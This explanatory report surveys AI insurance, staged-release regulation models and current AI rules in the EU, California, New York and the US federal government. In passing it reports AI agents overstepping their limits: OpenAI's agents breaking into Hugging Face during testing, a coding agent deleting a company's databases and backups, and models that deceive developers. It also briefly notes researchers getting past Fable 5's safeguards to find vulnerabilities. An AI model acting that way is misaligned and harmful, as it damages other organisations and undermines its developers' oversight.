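*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when insurers' safety efforts are likely to outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

Trout expects insurers to add little where customers already punish small, frequent failures. He sees more to gain from insuring catastrophes that harm third parties. Developers may neglect these risks because their founders are overconfident, because they are racing for market share, or because rivals would benefit from their safety research. How much insurers can correct this neglect depends on the conditions below.

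| | Insurers tend to do more | Insurers tend to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | A few policies carry very large possible losses | Losses are small and frequent, emerge decades later or come from criminals who adapt |
| Policyholder | A few companies that can supply good information | Many different consumers |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual, which its customers own | A general insurer, or a subsidiary that insures only its parent |
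| Market | One insurer keeps most of the benefit of its safety work | Competitors copy that work and undercut its prices |

Environmental insurance broadly fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse and at best helped slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Much of his other evidence comes from individual industries, and he says the model needs more testing.

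Liability law matters too, because an insurer can cut its losses by helping customers win lawsuits instead of helping them prevent accidents. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care by its industry's usual practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, with only the developer liable.

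Making only one party liable is called channelling. Without it, the developer, its cloud provider and the business using the model might each need insurance against the same disaster, which would tie up insurers' limited capital. But with channelling, the other parties have less reason to be careful. For example, a power company that gave an AI agent unnecessary control over its equipment would not have to pay for any resulting blackout.

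### Nuclear power

American utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channelled liability to plant operators, required them to carry insurance and committed the government to help with larger losses. Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on some of the required cover.

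As of 2024, each US nuclear plant site had $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which comes to roughly $15 billion for around 95 reactors. Operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

Each nuclear operator can therefore lose money from another's accident, as AI companies would under the proposal to make them jointly liable. Nuclear operators can also act on their shared interest in preventing accidents through their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which rates the safety of their plants.

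ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually private. ANI therefore seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

Insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study found that premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. With 100 reactors, that would mean an accident about every four years rather than every 200. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of that may have been luck, since insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the risk. After inflation, ANI has not substantially raised its maximum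 cover since 1957.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. There are few reactors, they stay in known places, and one regulator oversees them, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A scheme limited to frontier developers would have fewer companies to inspect, but its inspectors would have to rely on the same weak tests that make it hard for buyers and certifiers to judge a model.

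### What cyber insurers failed to measure

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly did not happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which a company could answer truthfully and still be insecure. For example, a company might require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but forget to switch it on for old accounts.

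Most cyber insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the price. This is the situation in the third row of the earlier table, where a fully insured company saves nothing by taking the precaution.

Schwarcz and Wolff think several things kept insurers from doing better. Companies hid attacks to protect their reputations, and attackers changed their methods, so old data became less useful. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing customers to less demanding rivals. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept details of a company's safeguards out of incident records, fearing that victims would use them in court. Without those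 details, insurers could not learn which safeguards worked.

Cyber insurance has had some successes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout points out that insurers have generally priced the total risk well. In 2017, they paid out only about 32% of premiums, despite two huge international attacks. But an insurer can predict its total losses without knowing which customers are safe, which is what a buyer choosing between two suppliers needs to know.

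Trout replies that even crude premiums can help. A developer whose premiums rise with the scale of its business may release its products less widely. Insurers can also make specific protections a condition of cover. Still, if premiums depend only on size, a careful developer and a careless one of the same size will pay the same.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI risks to be even harder to price, because there is little data on past harm and little agreement on which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks like crashes by self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. Insurers may lack even basic access to the most powerful models. CSIS reports that the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had been left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", because releases were restricted and the best models all scored near the top of benchmarks.

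Insurers also face the risk that one flaw in a shared model will hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay $10 million on average and almost never more than $20 million. If the only danger is a flaw in one model that would hit all of them together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, an executive at the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

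### Cover for businesses that use AI

Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, Hindustan Times reports. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risk. In late 2025, W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One of them removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

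By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it.

Businesses may find it hard to recover their losses from the developer instead. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, though OpenAI separately covers some intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $60,000 a year could recover no more than $60,000 for most other losses, even if a mistake by the model cost it millions.

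Specialist insurers sell cover for some of these losses:

- Munich Re and its customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. The limit is $50 million.
- Armilla covers poor performance, false answers and regulatory violations, for up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC, Trout's employer, offers cover of up to $50 million.

Armilla comes closest to assessing safety on the buyer's behalf. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses and checks whether a customer's risk management meets international standards. Armilla also refuses to cover medical diagnosis and mental health applications. It has more reason than an ordinary certifier to be strict, because it or its backers lose money when it approves a bad system. But Armilla may refuse coverage only because a risk is hard to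 price, and a policy that covers poor accuracy gives a buyer little evidence about whether criminals could misuse the model.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have not led to a general retreat from cyber cover. Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents, but it confirmed this 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so those plans were not a response to the admission. In late August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, though some were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, later told insurers that if they excluded AI, it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

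A victim of such a break-in may be better insured than the company whose agent caused it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or software. The agent's operator is not automatically covered for an attack on someone else. If victims' insurers pay and cannot recover the money from the developer, they will pass the cost on to potential victims through higher premiums, and the developer will have no additional reason to be careful.

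An agent can also cause damage without breaking in. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a software company's databases and backups in nine seconds, using access it already had. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* notes that a cyber policy might not cover this, because there was no intruder. Even policies that expressly cover AI may pay little, for example $500,000 under a policy with a headline limit of $5 million.

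### Cover for catastrophes at frontier developers

Frontier developers can buy far less insurance than they might need. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic had agreed to pay five times as much to settle a single copyright case. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told The Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if insurers offered it.

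Ordinary policies also leave out much of what makes a catastrophe expensive. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it does not give buyers an independent assessment of its owner's safety.

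Trout doubts that a broad insurance requirement would help. If the law made thousands of businesses carry $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would sell many small policies and wait to see what went wrong. He would instead require only the few frontier companies to carry at least $2 billion each for specified catastrophes, and would not let them use captives. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), adds that compulsory cover prevents adverse selection, because safer companies cannot drop out and leave insurers with the riskiest ones.

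Such a requirement could halt frontier development if nobody offered the insurance. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A developer that ignores a remote disaster might still take a bill that large seriously, especially if better safety work would reduce it.

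Compulsory insurance would do less to ensure that victims get paid when the richest companies cause the harm. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, while Google's parent and Microsoft each have assets worth hundreds of billions. For these companies, the case for requiring insurance depends on the insurer judging the danger better than they do, or making them act on what they already know.

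A mutual insurer would have some of the necessary expertise, because developers could lend it their engineers. If five developers shared its losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost the other four a total of $1.6 billion. As with joint liability, each would want the others inspected carefully but might be reluctant to let inspectors examine its own unreleased models.

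## Why release AI in stages under a regulator?

An insurer can refuse to cover a model, but the developer can usually release it anyway. Under staged regulation, a regulator could block the release or make the developer start with a small trial. Britain's financial regulator began running such trials, called sandboxes, in 2015.

Economists usually advise charging companies for the harm they cause and letting them decide when to release, but this works badly if a developer sincerely believes its system is safer than it is. The developer won't hold back to avoid costs it doesn't expect. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model disagreement over how safe a system is and conclude that a compulsory trial followed by a regulator's decision does better than a tax.

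### A trial on five users

The model has two periods and one developer, which has already built an AI system. In the first period, the developer decides how many people can use it. The system may harm its users, for example by manipulating them, or other people, for example by making fraud easier. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

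To illustrate the value of a trial with made-up numbers, suppose an AI system has 100 possible users, and each gets a benefit of 1 per period. Society believes there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, in which case it causes 8 in damage per user per period. Otherwise it causes none. Suppose also that a trial on five users always reveals whether the system is harmful, and that withdrawing the system stops the harm.

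In the first period, each user adds a benefit of 1 and expected damage of 1.6, for a net loss of 0.6. By the second period, everyone knows whether the system is harmful, so it stays on the market only if it is harmless. The table shows the total for both periods, first using society's estimate of the risk and then using a more optimistic developer's.

| Decision in the first period | Value if the chance of harm is 20% | Value if the chance of harm is 5% |
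|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release to all 100 users | −60 + 80 = 20 | 60 + 95 = 155 |
| Try it on 5 users, then decide | −3 + 80 = 77 | 3 + 95 = 98 |

Society wants the trial. The developer that puts the risk at 5% expects almost every user to benefit, so it sees a trial only as losing 95 customers for a period. It releases at once even if the law will make it pay for all the harm. The two sides would agree only if their estimates were both above or both below 12.5%, the risk at which the expected damage equals the benefit.

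Some developers may run trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues consider developers that themselves suffer part of the harm to society, and such a developer will start small if it is worried enough. They say many people used to find this implausible, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer doing it.

### A charge or a limit?

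If the developer and society agreed about the risk, charging for actual harm would work perfectly in this model, because the developer's expected profit would match the benefit to society. If they disagree, the regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the risk. A charge of 1.6 per user would make the optimistic developer lose 0.6 on each sale in the first period, so it would choose the trial on five users.

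The charge works less well when larger trials teach more. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that

probability of learning = (trial users / threshold)^α

The threshold is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The lower α is, the more likely a small trial is to give an answer. With a threshold of 100 and an α of ½, a trial on 25 users has a 50% chance of giving one. If it doesn't, society still puts the risk at 20% and does not release the system.

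| Users in the trial | Chance of learning the truth | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 15 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 44 | 66% | 27 |
| 64 | 80% | 26 |
| 100 | 100% | 20 |

The best trial has about 44 users. At a charge of 1.6, the optimistic developer would choose 63, because it is more confident that the trial will go well and let it sell to everyone. Raising the charge to about 1.71 would reduce its trial to 44 users, but a developer that shared society's estimate would then test on only 32. The right charge therefore depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot see. A developer that has to report its beliefs will overstate its worry to get a lower charge.

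Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator approves a full release if it expects the benefit to exceed the harm. If not, it requires a trial and sets a maximum number of users. In the second stage, it uses the trial results to decide whether to permit a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. An optimistic developer always wants to sell at least as many copies as the limit allows, so the regulator gets the right number of users without knowing what the developer believes. The rule also works if the developer could not pay for all the harm.

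The advantage of a limit over a charge can be small. In the example, a trial on 63 users is worth only about 1 less than the best trial. Relying on charges after the harm is a much larger mistake, which loses 57 in the first example. A regulator needs its own estimate of the risk to set either the charge or the limit. The result applies to ordinary charges that rise steadily with the number of users. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the right number of users would work as well as a limit, but it would effectively be a limit enforced by a severe fine.

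### Harm that users overlook

Whether the damage falls on users or on other people has made no difference so far, but it greatly affects what users will pay. If the whole 8 falls on users who know about the 20% risk, they expect to lose 0.6 by using the system and will not take it even for free. Cautious buyers can therefore restrain an optimistic developer, which would have to pay people to join a trial however safe it thinks the system is.

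Guerreiro and colleagues also study users who ignore the harm to themselves, which economists call an internality. One example is a person who relies on a chatbot because it saves effort now, and neglects the long-term effect on memory and independent thinking. These users pay the full price of 1, so the developer earns as much from a harmful system as from a harmless one. Developers in the model bear none of this harm, although they may suffer some of the harm to society. When users overlook harm to themselves, developers' choices therefore move further from what is best for society.

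These users differ from the buyers in Akerlof's market for lemons, who know that some products are bad and so offer less. A buyer of AI could be either kind. Erlei and colleagues ran a simulated AI market in which participants underestimated the number of bad systems when most were bad, which suggests that some buyers discount too little.

If users overlook the harm, requiring a trial isn't enough. Suppose the trial on five users shows that the system is harmful, but the regulator leaves the next decision to the market. Users keep paying 1 and the developer keeps selling. Society then loses an expected 60 in the second period as well as 3 in the trial. Removing only the regulator's power to withdraw the system therefore lowers the policy's value from 77 to −63.

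The regulator also has to measure something other than customer satisfaction. Students in a trial of an AI tutor might rate it highly and get better homework marks while learning less. To detect this, the regulator would need to test them later without the tutor and compare them with students who never used it.

### When the developer chooses how much risk to take

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, found instead that regulatory approval was not enough, and that compulsory testing came close to the best outcome when combined with liability.

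The two versions model different situations. In the 2023 version, the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but the developer chooses how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on others are more uncertain. If the developer pays nothing for harm, it chooses too much novelty, because it ignores most of the damage that even an approved system does to other people. Liability corrects this choice. In the 2026 version, the system already exists, so the developer doesn't choose its novelty.

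In the 2023 model, liability alone was enough if the developer could pay for all the damage. But a developer that can lose no more than its revenue releases too early. In the example, even one that accepts the 20% estimate would expect 160 from immediate release and only 84 from a trial on five users. A compulsory trial prevents the early release. If the trial shows that the system does 8 of damage for each 1 of revenue, the developer expects to lose everything it would earn from selling the system, so it withdraws it without an order from the regulator.

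Testing every system wastes time on the safe ones, though the 2023 version treats this as a minor drawback because trials usually last for only a fraction of a system's life. With testing, society sometimes prefers a more novel system than an unregulated developer would build, because it can withdraw the system if the trial goes badly.

Real developers choose how risky their systems are and may also be too optimistic about them. Neither version covers both problems, but together they suggest keeping liability alongside a staged release, since the regulator's approval may come too late to influence the design.

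### When a small trial teaches little

Under the learning formula, the first few users provide the most information. This is reasonable for common failures, which soon show up, but not for rare ones. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that the chance of a warning about a harmful system equals the share of the population using it. A trial on 5% of the population then has only a 5% chance of detecting a harmful system.

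This assumption reverses the answer when applied to the numbers from the first example. After a trial on five users without a warning, the estimated risk falls only from 20% to 19%, still too high for a full release, so the trial loses 3 with no benefit. A trial on half the population is worth −20, while releasing to everyone at once is still worth 20. Gans finds that when release is reversible, it is best to release to either everyone or no one, and that the need to learn can be a reason to release faster.

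The case for speed is weaker if some harms stay hidden even after a full release. Suppose a harmful system has a 1% chance of hurting each user but does 800 of damage when it does, so the average harm per user is still 8. Releasing it to all 100 users would miss the problem 37% of the time. Over two equal periods, immediate release is worth about −31, and the best decision is not to release at all. If the second period lasted ten times as long, immediate release would be worth about 228, because society could use what it learned for longer. But immediate release treats the whole population as test subjects, and it makes no sense when the harm could be catastrophic, because the first warning could be the catastrophe.

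Society can also learn about some harms without releasing anything, which Gans calls lab learning. This works best when people and systems behave in the laboratory much as they do outside it. Specialists can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons without releasing the model to the public. They probably should, because a trial limited to trusted customers would include few people who want to build such weapons. How schools will adapt to AI over several years is much harder to study in a laboratory.

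*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) argues for checking a system after a company has trained it but before anyone uses it. Its example is a lender's automated credit policy. If many borrowers default, the policy may have been reckless, or the economy may have worsened. A regulator that examines the policy itself can avoid punishing the lender for bad luck, and can act before anyone gets a bad loan. These checks can be expensive, because the regulator may need the training data and people who can understand a complicated model. For frontier AI, they would also depend on tests that are still unreliable.

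A sensible sequence might therefore start with expert tests for severe misuse, followed by a small release to find common failures, and then a gradually wider release while the regulator watches for rarer ones.

### When a release cannot be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for delay in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back.

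In this model, society learns about the risk just by waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take ten years on average to arrive. If nothing has happened after five years, the estimated risk falls to 13%, and after ten years it falls to 8%. Society should therefore let the industries with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first, and add others as the estimated risk falls. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

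Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a disaster would do great damage, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. The possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a short delay gives up little compared with the much larger benefits still to come. But they assume that the technology improves at the same rate however many industries use it. In practice, customers' payments help fund the next model, so delay may also slow the improvement. They also assume that society learns as much when nobody uses the technology as when people do, the assumption Gans rejects.

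In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from spreading false information that does terrible harm to democracy. A different tax for each industry could correct both problems. If that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. They describe their work as a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

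An irreversible release is worse when anyone can get the model. If the five trial users could never stop using a harmful system, but everyone else could still avoid it, the trial would be worth 70 instead of 77. If the first release puts the model online for anyone to download, the developer cannot limit it to five people or take it back, and society's expected loss is 120 over the two periods. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule for this case is to allow the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

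A developer can often start with the reversible part of a release. It could run the model on its own servers for five users, and let the public download the model only if the trial shows that it is harmless. In the example, this preserves the full value of 77. The regulator would have to be stricter about approving the download than about approving an ordinary expansion, because it could not reverse a mistaken approval.

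Gans finds that when release is irreversible, the chance to learn from use is a reason for a regulator that expects the technology to be beneficial to slow down. The same chance may sometimes justify a partial release that a regulator expecting harm would otherwise forbid. With a 10% risk and the same benefits and damage as before, the best choice in his model is to release to about 64 of the 100 users in the first period. That is worth about 49, compared with 40 for releasing to everyone.

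### When the regulator is wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues measure the benefit to society using the regulator's beliefs, so in their model the developer is always too optimistic. In reality the developer might be right. If the true risk is 5%, the trial is worth 98 and immediate release is worth 155, so requiring the trial loses 57 of that benefit. If the true risk is 20%, skipping the trial loses the same amount. The two losses happen to be equal with these numbers, but if a harmful system did more damage, skipping a necessary trial would be the worse mistake.

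A regulator can also be too relaxed. If it estimates the risk at 10%, it approves a full release at once, and the two-stage rule then gives no more protection in the first period than having no rule.

Regulators may also know less than developers. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a policy that protects a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, if at all. The best policy in their model charges the developer a fixed fee to take part and nothing more as development continues, but sets a firm limit at which the developer has to stop. The developer can stop earlier if it gets bad news, but it can't continue past the limit because of good news that only it has seen.

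The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer in the running example bears half of the harm, so it wants to continue whenever it thinks the risk is below 25%, while society wants to stop above 12.5%. After months without an accident, the developer lowers its estimate of the risk from 24% to 18%. It becomes more confident and continues, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop it. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail very badly in this situation.

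Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the regulator raise or lower the initial limit on the technology, but only in response to changes in the regulator's own beliefs. Their policy therefore depends heavily on the regulator's expertise. If the regulator learns slowly, the limit may hold back a safe system for years. The policy is also designed for the worst case, so it may be too strict when the developer has good information and mostly agrees with the regulator.

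Dominant companies may also influence the regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues call it a significant risk but leave it out of their model. In the first example, society loses 700 in the second period if the regulator approves a system that the trial has shown to be harmful. If a captured regulator approved such systems more than 55% of the time, the scheme would be worse than never releasing anything. An established developer could also persuade the regulator to keep a rival's harmless system in trials.

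Publishing the criteria before a trial and the results after it would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot. It would not help if the regulator chose a trial too small to find the harm, because the results would look reassuring to everyone.

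## What do current risk-based rules require before and after release?

In a staged release, a regulator sees the results of a small trial and can refuse a bigger one. Few AI rules in force in December 2026 give a regulator that role. Most instead require developers to assess their own systems, disclose some of the results and report serious incidents. European authorities can also order a model off the market, and in June the US government used export controls to take one off sale.

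### Europe's high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for most systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour. It treats others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and the safety parts of products such as medical devices. Chatbot providers mainly have to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for ordinary spam filters.

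A company that sells a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the company will judge for itself whether it has met these requirements. Outside bodies will mainly check some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices.

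The system will carry the CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity, whether or not an outside body was involved. If one was, its identification number appears beside the mark. The seller must also give the system's accuracy and known limits in its instructions. A bank choosing a credit-scoring system would learn something useful from these instructions, although they would usually be the seller's own account.

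Buyers cannot rely on any of this yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, and postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The bans already apply, and the EU has just added one. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

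### Frontier models in Europe

A frontier model has no single use, so the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to the list. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

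Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes down how much risk it will accept. Around the time of each release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. It should also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

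The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. However, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. In September, after several developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

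So far the Commission has asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they covered the use of outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. In November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

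Virkkunen described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. The Act requires testing but does not bar a company from doing it internally, and only the Code calls for independent evaluators. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore dispute her reading.

A bigger dispute concerns models that are not yet on sale. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official answers that the rules do not apply during a test but start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts reject this view, the AI Office will have little power over a developer's newest models until the developer sells them.

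The Code gives buyers less information than it gives the AI Office. Businesses that build on a model can get documentation of its abilities and limits. The full safety reports go to the AI Office, and developers have to publish summaries only if doing so would help assess or reduce the risk.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on informing the public. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the extent to which outsiders took part in it. They must also report to the state on risks from models they use only internally,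 which the European Act may not cover.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
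| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Can the state stop a release? | No | No |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so the fines alone should not worry it much. It may worry more that a false statement or broken promise would come up in a lawsuit.

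Compulsory disclosure helps buyers interpret a developer's silence, because they know a risk assessment should exist. But the developer still chooses the tests, and neither state checks the results. The Illinois and California audit laws may narrow this gap.

Both laws also focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hospital would learn little from the reports about how often a model gives bad medical advice. The attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable in California, because most of the law's categories require death or injury. But developers do have to report a model that deceives them in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, so whether the attack was reportable could depend on what OpenAI found in its agents' records.

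### Federal testing and the suspension of Fable 5

No federal law requires developers to have frontier models tested before release. Developers instead sign agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that has since been renamed CAISSI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to the center's parent institute (NIST, 2026). This lets evaluators see what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

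On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

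On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

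The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that when it repeated the work, all eight other models it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could check it. The government has not published its own analysis.

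Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In its letter, it cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce also relied on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Another developer could not tell from the letter how strong its own safeguards would have to be.

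OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the suspension. The White House asked it to start with a small group, so on 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

In *What Should Be Done*, a June post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball calls all this a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Ball, who also proposed the voluntary scheme for certifying developers, worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI strategy. The post has a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a tie to one of the companies affected.

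The text of the order contradicts Ball's account of the law. The government suspended Fable 5 under a separate export power, which the order did not change. OpenAI's limited release was formally voluntary. When a source said that the government had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

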